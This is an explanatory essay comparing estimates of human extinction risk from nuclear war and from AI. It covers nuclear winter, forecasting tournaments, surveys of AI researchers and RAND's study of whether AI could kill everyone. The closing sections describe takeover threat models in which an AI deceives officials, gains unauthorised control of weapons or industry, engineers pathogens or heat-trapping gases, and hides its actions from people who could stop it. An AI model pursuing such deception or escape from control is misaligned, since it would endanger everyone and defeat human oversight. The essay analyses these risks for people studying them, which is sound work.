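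Conservation biologists use a different measure, effective population size (*N*ₑ), which is the size of an idealised population that would lose genetic variation as fast as the real one does. It is usually well below the number of individuals. Their 50/500 rule, described in *Spatio‐Temporal Changes in Effective Population Size in an Expanding Metapopulation*, requires an *N*ₑ of 50 to avoid harmful inbreeding in the short term and 500 to preserve the capacity to adapt. A population loses 1/(2*N*ₑ) of its variation in each generation, so over 20 generations, or about 500 years, one with an *N*ₑ of 50 would lose 18 per cent and one with an *N*ₑ of 500 would lose 2 per cent.

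Some biologists want to double both numbers, to 100 and 1,000, and others see no need. If the effective size were a fifth of the head count, an effective population of 1,000 would require 5,000 people. *Mars Colonization* cites Impey, who also put the minimum for a lasting colony at 5,000. Five thousand people is 0.00006 per cent of the people alive today.

Humanity's survival could depend on how survivors were grouped as well as how many there were. A town of 5,000 people would probably be safe from inbreeding, but the same number split into 100 isolated bands of 50 might die out one band at a time. Nuclear winter could scatter survivors in this way, though not in places like Australia, where whole societies might survive.

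### Reasons to leave extinction open

Scouras concludes that there is "no credible scenario in which humans do not survive to repopulate the earth". Steven Starr, a senior scientist at the campaign group Physicians for Social Responsibility, is much less confident. In *Nuclear War, Nuclear Winter, and Human Extinction*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, he expects temperatures in the main farming regions of North America and Eurasia to fall below freezing every day for one to three years. Growing seasons would disappear, probably for a decade or longer, and most people and large animals would starve. Starr asks whether the few survivors could live in an environment poisoned by radiation and by chemicals from ruined cities.

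He leaves the question open, granting that extinction is debatable and saying there is essentially no way to know without fighting the war. His evidence supports mass death much better than extinction. The daily frosts would be in the north, and by his figures the Southern Hemisphere would lose up to 35 per cent of its sunlight, half the loss in the north.

Errors in the models are a better reason for doubt, because one mistake could affect every refuge at once. If humanity's survival depended on five islands, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of failing, the chance of losing all five would be 1 in 100,000. But if there were also a 1 per cent chance that the models badly underestimate the cooling in the south, and such an error raised each island's chance of failing to 90 per cent, the chance of losing all five would be about 0.6 per cent, nearly 600 times higher. Almost all of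 that risk would come from the possibility that the models are wrong. These numbers are invented, and people would survive outside the five islands too, but they show why a long list of refuges is less reassuring if all of them depend on the same forecast.

Arsenals could also grow. Ladish's conclusion applies to existing weapons. He notes that the world once had about 70,000 warheads and that new designs might be more dangerous. Asked about an arsenal a hundred times larger, Oman thought it would raise the risk of extinction by much less than a hundredfold, because attackers would run out of cities to burn. He was more concerned about how far the war involved the Southern Hemisphere, where many of the best refuges are.

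Finally, *Extinction of the human species* considers nuclear war unlikely to cause extinction directly but expects it to leave the world much less able to deal with other threats. One such threat is disease, which contributed to 3.7 per cent of the known extinctions of species between 1500 and 2008. A pandemic among starving people without hospitals would be deadlier than the same pandemic today. A war might also release a disease, if a state used its biological weapons or lost control of them. But a war that stopped ships and aircraft would also slow the spread of infection, and islands do comparatively well in pandemics. Jehn and colleagues report that during Covid-19 islands had about 65 excess deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 194 elsewhere.

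Extinction is therefore very unlikely with today's weapons, but the evidence does not justify saying there is "no credible scenario" for it. Nobody has tested the combinations of cold, disease and further fighting that might threaten the last refuges, but those who leave the question open have not described in detail how the last few thousand people would die.

### Would the survivors rebuild?

Scouras uses "existential" to mean extinction, so his conclusion does not cover an unrecoverable collapse. He thinks a nuclear war might set civilisation back by centuries. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Global Risk*, the most important question about nuclear winter is whether it would permanently harm civilisation, ahead of how many people it would kill.

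Johannes Kattan, writing in the *Intergenerational Justice Review* in 2022, favoured treating extinction and collapse separately. Biologists can define extinction precisely, whereas the loss of humanity's "potential" depends on what someone thinks the future should be like. If one estimate covers both, readers cannot tell how much of it is a forecast about deaths and how much is a judgement about values. Separate estimates would be clearer, as long as nobody mistakes a low chance of extinction for a low chance of permanent harm.

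Kattan expects survivors to recover, even from a disaster that killed 99 per cent of humanity. They would have books, memories and working machines to copy. They could salvage metal from the ruins of cities instead of mining it, and they would inherit crops and farm animals that took thousands of years to breed. He points to the Black Death, which killed about a third of Europe's population without bringing down any major society. Wages rose afterwards because workers were scarce. But unlike a nuclear war, the plague left fields and buildings intact.

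Fuel might be the largest physical obstacle. Early industry burned coal that lay near the surface, and much of that coal is gone. Survivors could burn wood or waste plastic and build water wheels and dams, but nobody knows whether a society could industrialise from scratch that way. A country that kept some of its industry running would have a much better chance.

New Zealand shows how hard that might be. Ord found it difficult to see why the country would not "make it through with most of their technology (and institutions) intact". Boyd and Wilson disagree. New Zealand has closed its only oil refinery and imports all its diesel, which farmers need to harvest crops and lorries need to deliver them. It also imports tyres, lubricants and spare parts, and often flies in experts to repair important machines. They think that without trade, one failure could lead to another until the country was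 at roughly the level of an eighteenth-century farming society. Its people might well have enough to eat but lose most of what they would need to help rebuild the rest of the world.

Institutions would matter too. Boyd and Wilson mention banks that keep their records on computers overseas and cities that frightened people might abandon. Survivors might also fight again, because countries would probably hold many nuclear weapons in reserve during the first war. Kattan replies that a catastrophe also makes another one harder to cause, since a ruined country cannot easily maintain missiles or build new ones.

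Civilisation would be more likely to recover if survivors had a long time to rebuild it. *Extinction of the human species* cites an estimate that natural disasters have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of wiping out humanity in any given year, so survivors could have hundreds of thousands of years. If they had even a 1 per cent chance of rebuilding industry in each century, their chance of still having failed after 100,000 years would be about 1 in 23,000.

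That calculation assumes that every century brings a fresh chance. But if the lack of easily mined coal makes industry impossible, it will still be impossible in the thousandth century. People in several parts of the world invented farming independently, but industrialisation began only once and then spread, so nobody can say how likely industrialisation would be to happen again.

Kattan also argues that conditions too harsh for recovery would probably be too harsh for survival. That is doubtful, since humans lived without industry for almost all of their roughly 300,000-year history. A permanent pre-industrial world is possible. The main reasons to think it unlikely are how much survivors would inherit and how long they would have to use it.

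### A worse future without extinction or collapse

Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written about both nuclear war and AI, agrees that people should not treat nuclear war mainly as a direct extinction risk, and he thinks Ord's estimate is too high. But he argues that asking only whether today's arsenals could kill everyone misses most of the existential risk from nuclear war, because a war could make other permanent disasters more likely.

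Shulman gives several examples of dangers from nuclear war that don't require a severe nuclear winter. War could end international cooperation on other dangers, and a state might release its entire stock of biological weapons at once. Today's liberal democracies are partly the result of luck, and the countries that replaced them might be worse. If a war with Russia destroyed the NATO countries' economies, China might lead the development of powerful AI, which Shulman thinks would greatly raise the chance of a permanent dictatorship.

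Vasco Grilo, who has published one of the lowest estimates of nuclear extinction risk, accepts that these effects could matter but doubts they are likely. He would not be surprised if the chance of a nuclear war leading to a lock-in through AI this century were below 1 in 100 million. He also asked Shulman for evidence about the release of biological weapons and noted that little research exists on any of these questions.

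Grilo is right that Shulman describes possible routes without showing how probable they are. But Grilo's own figure is no better supported, and it is remarkably low for a chain of political events that nobody has studied closely. A world war that destroyed several great powers would change who governs the survivors and what they believe. Whether such changes would become permanent is uncertain and cannot be determined from the number of survivors.

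### Four estimates of different things

The published probabilities differ enormously, partly because they answer different questions:

| | Outcome | Condition | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oman | Nobody left alive | A war that puts up 150 Tg of soot | None: the chance per war | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Ladish | Extinction | A war in which the major powers use their full arsenals | None: the chance per war | Below 1 in 100 |
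| Ord | Existential catastrophe, including unrecoverable collapse | None | The next 100 years | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Grilo | Extinction | None | One year between 2025 and 2050 | 5.93 in a trillion |

Oman gave his range in 2012 in answer to a question from Shulman. He compared the 150 Tg war with the eruption of the Toba supervolcano in Indonesia about 74,000 years ago, which he thought had cooled the world by a similar amount. People survived that eruption, though some scientists believed it had nearly wiped out humanity, and our ancestors must also have lived through many earlier eruptions of that size. Oman saw a 20 to 30 per cent chance that a nuclear winter would be materially worse than Toba in the north, but only about a 1 to 5 per cent chance in the south.

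Newer evidence suggests that Toba did not come close to ending the species. If the cooling was as severe as Oman assumed, this is reassuring about nuclear winter, because people survived it without farms or stored grain. If the cooling was mild, we can learn little about nuclear winter from Toba. Oman himself said that he had never made such an estimate before and might be very wrong.

Converting Oman's figure into a risk per century requires a guess about how likely the war is. If a 150 Tg war has a 0.1 per cent chance each year, it has about a 10 per cent chance over a century. At the top of Oman's range, the chance of extinction this century would then be about 1 in 100,000, a hundredth of Ord's 1 in 1,000. Someone who accepted both figures would have to believe that about 99 per cent of the existential risk from nuclear war comes from something other than extinction through nuclear winter.

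### How Grilo reached 5.93 in a trillion

Grilo began by multiplying three numbers:

- **A nuclear attack:** a 1.31 per cent chance per year, which he derived from a forecasting website's estimate of 29 per cent before 2050.
- **Too little food worldwide:** a 4.22 per cent chance if there is an attack. He ran a million simulated wars with different numbers of explosions, targets and amounts of soot, and counted how often the soot passed 84 Tg. Above that level, he calculated, the world could not produce enough food for everyone even with equal sharing within and between countries.
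- **Extinction:** a 1 in a million chance if there is too little food. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, so its average chance of dying out in any one year is about 1 in a million.

The result is 5.53 in 10 billion per year. Grilo made a second estimate from the death tolls of past wars, using 111 statistical models, and got 6.36 in 100 trillion. He combined the two using their geometric mean, the square root of their product. This gave 5.93 in a trillion, or about 1 in 170 billion per year.

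The last of the three factors is the weakest. Critics objected that a species' average lifespan describes ordinary times and says little about its chances in a worldwide famine. Grilo answered that humans are normally much safer than other mammals, so a famine would only put them in the position of a typical species. This is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. Keeping his first two factors and changing only the third gives:

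| Chance of extinction if food runs short | Annual risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million (Grilo) | 1 in 1.8 billion |
| 1 in 100,000 (the bottom of Oman's range) | 1 in 180 million |
| 1 in 10,000 (the top of Oman's range) | 1 in 18 million |
| 1 in 100 (Ladish's upper limit) | 1 in 180,000 |

The lower rows probably give higher figures than Oman and Ladish would, because both had in mind larger wars than the smallest that would exceed Grilo's 84 Tg threshold. Even so, changing one judgement about human survival can change the answer by a factor of ten thousand.

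Grilo's result also depends on tathe geometric mean of two estimates. An ordinary average would have been about 47 times higher. One critic argued that a probability used to compare risks should reflect every possibility a person takes seriously. Suppose you are 90 per cent sure that a risk is practically zero but think there is a 10 per cent chance that it is 1 in 100,000. Your overall estimate should then be about 1 in a million, however close to zero the more likely figure is.

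The same critic asked whether anyone could make 170 billion predictions of this kind and be wrong only once. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks' models treated as practically impossible some losses that then happened, because the models were wrong. Grilo replied that some events really are that improbable, such as a person growing ten metres tall, and that his 1 in a million already allowed for unknown dangers. But people have measured billions of human heights, and nobody has observed a full-scale nuclear war. The record of past wars doesn't make up for that lack of evidence. Grilo mentions another model of the same kind of data that puts the annual risk of extinction from war at 1 in 10,000, more than a billion times his own estimate from past wars.

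Grilo also compared his result with Ord's 1 in 1,000 per century, which comes to about 1 in 100,000 per year, or 1.69 million times Grilo's figure. Grilo took this as a sign that Ord had greatly overestimated the risk, though he acknowledged that the two numbers are not directly comparable, since only Ord's includes a world where people survive but never rebuild.

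## How much do forecasts change when the severity threshold moves?

Grilo and Ord gave forecasts for different outcomes, so we can't tell how much of the gap between them comes from the outcome and how much from the forecaster. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute avoided this problem by asking the same people about two levels of harm. Its superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause human extinction.

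### The 2022 tournament

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in AI, nuclear weapons and other fields. The superforecasters had mostly proved their accuracy on political and economic questions that would be settled within about two years. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone, then joined online teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Later, each superforecaster team merged with an expert team, and everyone debated the questions again and submitted new forecasts. The organisers offered prizes for persuasive written arguments and bonuses for accuracy, but few people changed their minds.

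In the tournament, a "catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and "extinction" meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) points out that even a catastrophe requires at least 800 million deaths, so forecasts of nuclear catastrophe are much lower than forecasts of nuclear war.

These are the median forecasts for 2100. The nuclear figures come from the institute's own summary and the AI figures from its post on the EA Forum:

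| Danger and group | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction as a share of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 88 superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% (1 in 54) |
| Nuclear weapons, 13 nuclear experts | 8% | 0.55% | 6.9% (1 in 15) |
| AI, 88 superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 17.8% (1 in 6) |
| AI, about 30 AI experts | 12% | 3% | 25% (1 in 4) |

Both groups apparently thought an AI catastrophe was much more likely than a nuclear one to cause human extinction. The superforecasters' ratio is almost ten times as high for AI as for nuclear weapons, and the experts' is between three and four times as high. The expert comparison is weaker because different people made the forecasts for each danger.

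The teams gave some of the reasons in their written arguments. Several forecasters pointed to the southern and remote regions that a nuclear war would largely miss. Some argued that an AI might use up resources that all humans need or make the environment uninhabitable. Others doubted that an AI would bother to hunt down millions of people in remote places.

The organisers also asked how participants would divide extra money among the dangers. Both groups gave AI the largest share, even though the superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was more likely than an AI one. After the tournament, the superforecasters gave nuclear weapons the largest share of an imaginary $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on any of these dangers.

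Moving the threshold from catastrophe to extinction also widened the disagreement about nuclear war. The nuclear experts' forecast was twice the superforecasters' for catastrophe and about seven times theirs for extinction. The institute suggests that the gap widened because the two groups disagreed more about nuclear winter than about the chance of a war. Thirteen nuclear experts are too few to establish this, but the other experts' answers fit the explanation. For a nuclear catastrophe, specialists in existential risk generally gave 7.24 per cent and experts from other fields gave 8 per cent, both close to the nuclear experts' figure. For extinction, the specialists gave 0.7 per cent and the experts from other fields 0.19 per cent, nearly a fourfold difference.

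The ratio depends on the deadline too:

| Extinction as a share of catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, superforecasters | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1.9% |
| Nuclear weapons, nuclear experts | 2% | 3.5% | 6.9% |
| AI, superforecasters | 1% | 4.1% | 17.8% |
| AI, AI experts | 5.7% | 22% | 25% |

The rise for AI may reflect forecasters' expectation that later systems would be more capable. That cannot explain the rise for nuclear weapons, and the superforecasters expected warhead numbers to grow by only about 5 per cent between 2030 and 2040. A simpler explanation for both is that extinction can take years, so a catastrophe in 2029 would leave little time for the last survivors to die before the deadline.

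### Why the ratio is not a conditional probability

The median forecaster on one of the tournament's questions may not be the median forecaster on the other, so the last row of the first table doesn't show that there is a one in four chance that AI kills everyone if it kills a tenth of humanity.

Suppose three people answer both questions:

| | Catastrophe | Extinction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
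| First forecaster | 2% | 1% | 1 in 2 |
| Second forecaster | 4% | 0.04% | 1 in 100 |
| Third forecaster | 20% | 2% | 1 in 10 |
| Medians of the columns | 4% | 1% | 1 in 4 |

The ratio of the medians is one in four, which none of the three people believes. The median of their individual ratios is one in ten. To estimate the conditional probability, the organisers would have to ask for it directly or calculate each person's ratio before taking the median.

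Even a single person's ratio can be misleading for catastrophes near the deadline. Someone who expected a catastrophe in 2095 to cause human extinction by 2110 would count it in the first column but not in the second.

The difference between AI and nuclear weapons probably reflects what the superforecasters believed, because it is large and the same 88 people answered all four questions, but the exact values are much less reliable.

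### Scoring forecasts of extinction

Nobody can score a forecast of human extinction, because no one would be left to check it if extinction happened, and survival is consistent with both a 0.074 per cent and a 3 per cent forecast. For other rare events, people can collect many similar forecasts and count how often they come true. At 0.074 per cent, they would need about 1,350 forecasts to expect one to come true.

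Before the tournament began, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) pointed out that forecasting contests reward accuracy, but feedback on existential risks comes too slowly for that. The tournament therefore used "reciprocal scoring" for questions about years after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and the most accurate predictions of others' forecasts scored highest. The hope is that people who are good at this are also good at predicting events.

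The best scorers in each group were less worried than the rest. The top fifth of AI experts gave medians of 3 per cent for an AI catastrophe and 0.24 per cent for extinction, or one extinction for every 12 or 13 catastrophes instead of one for every 4. The top fifth of superforecasters gave 1.82 and 0.088 per cent, or about one for every 21. But these groups had only 5 and 16 members, and the superforecasters' advantage came entirely from predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they may have known. Rewarding people for knowing what their colleagues think could favour the conventional view even if it is wrong.

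In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found another sign that the lack of feedback matters. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future, and they overestimated how worried other people were.

Estimates of very small probabilities also depend on how the organisers ask for them. In a separate survey of the public, people's estimates of the probability of extinction from AI were nearly a million times lower when they answered in odds, with examples of other rare events, than when they answered in percentages. In the discussion below Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, an institute staff member expected a much smaller effect on superforecasters and experts, because they are more used to such numbers or had already thought about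 the subject. A critic replied that even a thousandfold effect would transform the results. If the format affects the rarer outcome more, it would also distort the ratios.

At the other extreme, Grilo found that 10 of 161 participants gave nuclear extinction by 2100 a probability of exactly zero. That cannot be right, since it would mean that no evidence could change their minds. The experts were also unusual in that about 42 per cent had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which takes a strong interest in these risks, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters.

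### How the AI forecasts have fared since 2022

Participants gave the AI figures more than four years ago, before ChatGPT came out. Some of the tournament's short-term questions have since been settled. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checked the 38 questions, out of 172, that had known answers.

Superforecasters and AI experts both underestimated how quickly AI would improve. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance by then, and AI experts 8.6 per cent. Across that question and three other tests of AI, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts 24.6 per cent.

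This doesn't show that the experts were right about extinction. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy did not correlate significantly with a person's estimate of any of the long-term risks. A forecaster could misjudge how soon AI would solve hard mathematics problems and still be right about whether it would kill people.

Faster progress matters to anyone whose low forecast depended on advanced AI arriving late. In a survey after the tournament, participants considered a world in which, by 2070, AI could fully replace human labour or had changed the economy as much as that would. Assuming such a world, the superforecasters who answered put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 1 per cent, up from their earlier 0.225 per cent, and the AI experts put it at 6 per cent, up from 2 per cent. For readers who now expect such AI well before 2070, these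 higher figures are probably the better record of what the participants thought.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports newer forecasts at two very different thresholds. The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel answered the questions between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that, by the end of 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters gave 70 per cent and the public 35 per cent.

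For an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, the experts gave two forecasts, depending on how fast AI improves by 2030:

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Raising the threshold from 50 deaths to about 820 million therefore lowers the forecast for 2050 from 62 per cent to between 1 and 5 per cent. Part of that drop may be because only the first forecast counts events that would cost $100 billion and kill no one. It would be seriously misleading to summarise the second forecast as "Experts expect an AI disaster", though that is a fair summary of the first.

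The panel's 10 per cent for rapid progress is close to the 12 per cent that AI experts gave in 2022, but the forecasters were different people, so the comparison gives little evidence of whether anyone has changed their mind. The highlighted results also do not cover extinction, so they cannot be used to update the 2022 ratios.

The institute did improve on the earlier calculation in one respect, by working out each person's ratio of AI risk to total catastrophic risk before taking the median. Among the experts, the median share attributed to AI was about two-thirds with rapid progress and about 30 per cent with slow progress.

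### How AI researchers' answers depend on the question

Surveys of AI researchers reach far more people than tournaments do, but each person spends much less time on the answers. The largest was the work of Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023 they surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals, about 15 per cent of those they contacted. They asked about the worst outcomes in four ways:

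| Outcome in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" long-run result, "e.g. human extinction", once AI can outperform people at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| Extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", caused by AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| The same, caused by people's inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

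Any disaster caused by people's failure to control AI (the last row) is also a disaster caused by AI (the second row), so the last row's probability should be the same or lower. Yet its median was twice as high. Different researchers answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the gap is unlikely to be chance, because a smaller survey in 2022 had produced the same two medians. Naming a cause probably helps people imagine the outcome, which makes it seem more likely.

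Adding a time limit had little effect. The median stayed at 5 per cent and the mean fell by less than two percentage points. Either the researchers thought nearly all the danger would come within a century, or they gave a round number in both cases to mean "unlikely but worth worrying about".

None of the four questions is about extinction alone. Someone who answered 5 per cent could have had in mind everybody dying or people surviving without power over their future. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* left out the second possibility. It also presented the median of very different answers as a shared belief, although at least 38 per cent of the researchers gave 10 per cent or more on each version of the question.

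The nearest comparison for extinction alone is the tournament, where AI experts gave a median of 3 per cent by 2100. The gap of two percentage points between this and the survey figure is not a reliable measure of the risk that disempowerment adds, because the two groups differed. About 30 people answered the tournament question, after months of discussion, while the survey respondents were a different and much larger group. To measure how much disempowerment adds, a survey would need to ask a random half of its sample about extinction alone and the other half about extinction or disempowerment.

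Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the framing of the survey's questions. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, replies in its *FAQ* that everyone who completed it was asked about such outcomes in two ways, and that all four questions got similar results. This is a good defence against the charge that one oddly worded sentence produced the 5 per cent. It is a weaker defence against the problem of odds and percentages, because all four questions asked for percentages, and it doesn't separate extinction from disempowerment.

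### The ambiguity of "p(doom)"

People who work on AI often sum up their views in a single number, "p(doom)", the probability of doom. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99 per cent and the AI pioneer Yann LeCun at effectively zero. Different definitions of doom could not explain a gap that wide, but they may be the only reason people between those extremes give different numbers.

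Ryan Greenblatt's estimates in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* differ widely depending on whether they measure extinction or deaths. He guesses that if AI systems working against their developers' intentions seize effectively all power, human extinction within 300 years is about 25 per cent likely. If humanity survives, he expects about 35 per cent of people to die. The expected share of people killed is therefore 25 per cent plus 35 per cent of the remaining 75 per cent, or about half.

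Suppose someone accepts these guesses and puts the chance of such a takeover at 40 per cent. Their "p(doom)" is then 40 per cent if doom means losing power to AI and 10 per cent if it means extinction. Listeners might call this person an alarmist or a moderate depending on which number they hear, though the person's beliefs are the same.

Greenblatt's 25 per cent matches the ratio for AI experts in the tournament only by coincidence. His figure is conditional on a takeover, which might kill few people, while the tournament ratio is conditional on a catastrophe that has already killed a tenth of humanity.

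Defining doom as "extinction or disempowerment" is still somewhat ambiguous. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit on existential risk gave a median probability of 25 per cent for "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment" before 2100, with answers ranging from 5 to 95 per cent. One put extinction below 10 per cent but considered permanent disempowerment a significant possibility. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it, even if today's kind of humans no longer existed. These two could have given different answers even if they expected the same future.

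A useful estimate also needs a deadline. A 2023 Forecasting Research Institute study, described on the EA Forum, used 2100. Eleven people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks discussing the chance of an existential catastrophe by that date. The organisers defined this as extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, either the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year or the population stayed below one million. The worried group's final median was 20 per cent, more than 160 times the sceptics' 0.12 per cent.

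The organisers then asked about a wider set of outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and average well-being below 4 out of 10. The worried group gave this a 40 per cent chance and the sceptics 30 per cent. Both the severity threshold and the deadline had changed, so nobody can say exactly how much each affected the forecasts. The deadline probably mattered a great deal, because the groups disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

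## Could AI kill every human, judged by the tests applied to nuclear war?

The forecasters who thought AI was more likely than nuclear weapons to cause human extinction did not have to show, step by step, how it could. In May 2025, Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND tried to do this in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. They found no plausible way for an AI to kill everyone with nuclear weapons, but could not rule out extinction through engineered pathogens or deliberately heating the planet. Critics replied that an AI able to take control of the world could then kill people by any means it chose.

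### RAND's hypothesis

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer writes that the team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity". The team reasoned that humans are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely scattered for AI to kill them all.

They used the strictest possible severity threshold, the death of every human being, so a global catastrophe or the collapse of society did not count. They asked only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, leaving aside whether it would try. They chose three threats that people commonly regard as existential: nuclear war, pathogens and climate change. For climate change, they considered malicious geoengineering, or deliberately altering the climate to do harm.

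The word "conclusively" makes the hypothesis hard to refute. Finding scenarios that might work is not enough to refute it unless the team can show that they would, so the hypothesis could be true even if the risk were substantial. The team gave no probability, and Vermeer doubts that forecasts of AI extinction are much use to policymakers.

### Nuclear weapons

The RAND team considered three ways AI might start a nuclear war. A government might give AI a role in launch decisions, AI might deceive officials with propaganda or false technical signals, or it might gain unauthorised control of the weapons. According to ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), the team thought strict safeguards ruled this out "at present", but that the situation could change if states brought AI into the decision chain.

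Even if those safeguards failed and an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads held by the nine nuclear states, Vermeer would expect survivors, as do most researchers who have studied nuclear war. There are too few warheads to hit everyone directly or to irradiate all the world's farmland. If the AI aimed them where the most fuel would burn, the fires would still produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs.

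That last comparison is weaker than it sounds, because nobody knows how much less ash would still kill every human. But the team had generously assumed that the AI had every warhead, which took human decisions out of the forecast and left mostly physical questions.

### Pathogens and geoengineering

Vermeer and his co-authors thought that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that would kill nearly everyone infected. To cause extinction, an attacker would also have to reach people who had never met an infected person, which would be harder. Vermeer points out that even a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than enough survivors to revive the species.

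Remote communities would isolate themselves once they heard of such a pandemic, so an AI would need some other way to infect or kill them while the society that supplied its electricity was collapsing. The team could not say whether this scenario was likely, but did not rule it out.

The team thinks ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, because people could move towards the poles. But factories can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred million tonnes of these gases, less than the world's yearly output of plastic, would leave no habitable place on Earth.

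That is not much more than the 150 million tonnes of soot that modellers assume for a large nuclear war. The gases would be deadlier mainly because they last longer. If soot has an e-folding time of 8.7 years, only 0.3 per cent of it remains in the air after 50 years. Over the same period, 95 per cent of a gas with an e-folding time of 1,000 years would remain. People might live on stored grain and fish until the soot cleared, but the gas would last too long for them to do the same.

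The RAND team called geoengineering "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), but added that AI's role was unclear. People could in principle make the gases without AI, so this scenario has the weakest connection to AI, even though it has the clearest physical route to extinction.

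### The four capabilities

The team concluded that an AI would need all four of the following to cause extinction:

- **An objective:** it must aim to cause human extinction.
- **Physical control:** it must control key systems in the physical world, such as chemical plants or the means to launch missiles.
- **Deception:** it must persuade or deceive people into helping and hide its actions for long enough.
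- **Independence:** it must keep working without people to maintain it.

Vermeer considers it plausible that someone could build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. His most doubtful claim is that none of the team's scenarios could happen by accident. He rules out accidental geoengineering partly because the AI would have to hide a huge industrial project from people who would otherwise stop it. But if people had already lost the power to stop it, the AI wouldn't need to hide the project, and its industry might make the planet uninhabitable as a side effect. ABC News mentions a well-known thought experiment of this kind, in which an AI turns the whole Earth into paper clip factories without any malice towards humans.

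The attacker might also be a person using AI. In October 2026, a study in the medical journal *The Lancet* named malicious use of AI and nuclear war as dangers that could end humanity by 2100. They were among 17 global health threats the study covered, according to Euronews' *Malicious use of AI may end humanity by 2100, study says* (2026). Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) reports that both are unlikely.

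Human attackers using AI would supply the objective themselves and could do the physical work, but they would be less suited to completing an extinction. They would have to keep hunting for survivors after their own society had collapsed, and they too would have to die. People with AI could therefore more easily cause a global catastrophe than an extinction.

### Would there be time to respond?

Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon also claimed that an extinction threat from AI would unfold slowly enough for people to respond. Their scenarios partly support this. Manufacturing the gases and heating the planet would take time, and a pandemic would leave scattered groups of survivors that an AI would have to find.

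However, people may lose the ability to prevent extinction long before the last person dies. A nuclear war might be over in a day and its famine last for years, but nobody could remove the soot from the atmosphere. Similarly, people might live for decades after an AI had taken over the systems they would need to stop it.

An expert quoted in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) thinks extinction could come "quite quickly" through a rogue AI or more gradually. If it came quickly, people would have to rely on plans they had already made. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), published by another RAND group two months after the extinction study, recommended developing emergency procedures for cases in which human oversight fails to constrain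 an autonomous AI. Gradual extinction would be reassuring only if people noticed the danger early and could still act on it.

### Control first, extinction later

The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to draw public attention to these risks, published a reply in June 2025 titled *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. Its main objection is that those who seize power seldom do it by killing everyone. In May 1940 German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and the Netherlands, with nine million inhabitants, surrendered. The same ratio, roughly one death for every 7,800 people, would mean about a million deaths in today's world, a tenth of the usual threshold for a global catastrophe.

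The Observatory argues that once an AI was in control, it could cause extinction "by any means and over any timespan". If so, RAND's calculations apply only to the stage before an AI takes control. They show how hard it is to kill eight billion people who are free to hide, quarantine themselves and fight back, but people might be unable to do any of these things once an AI was in control.

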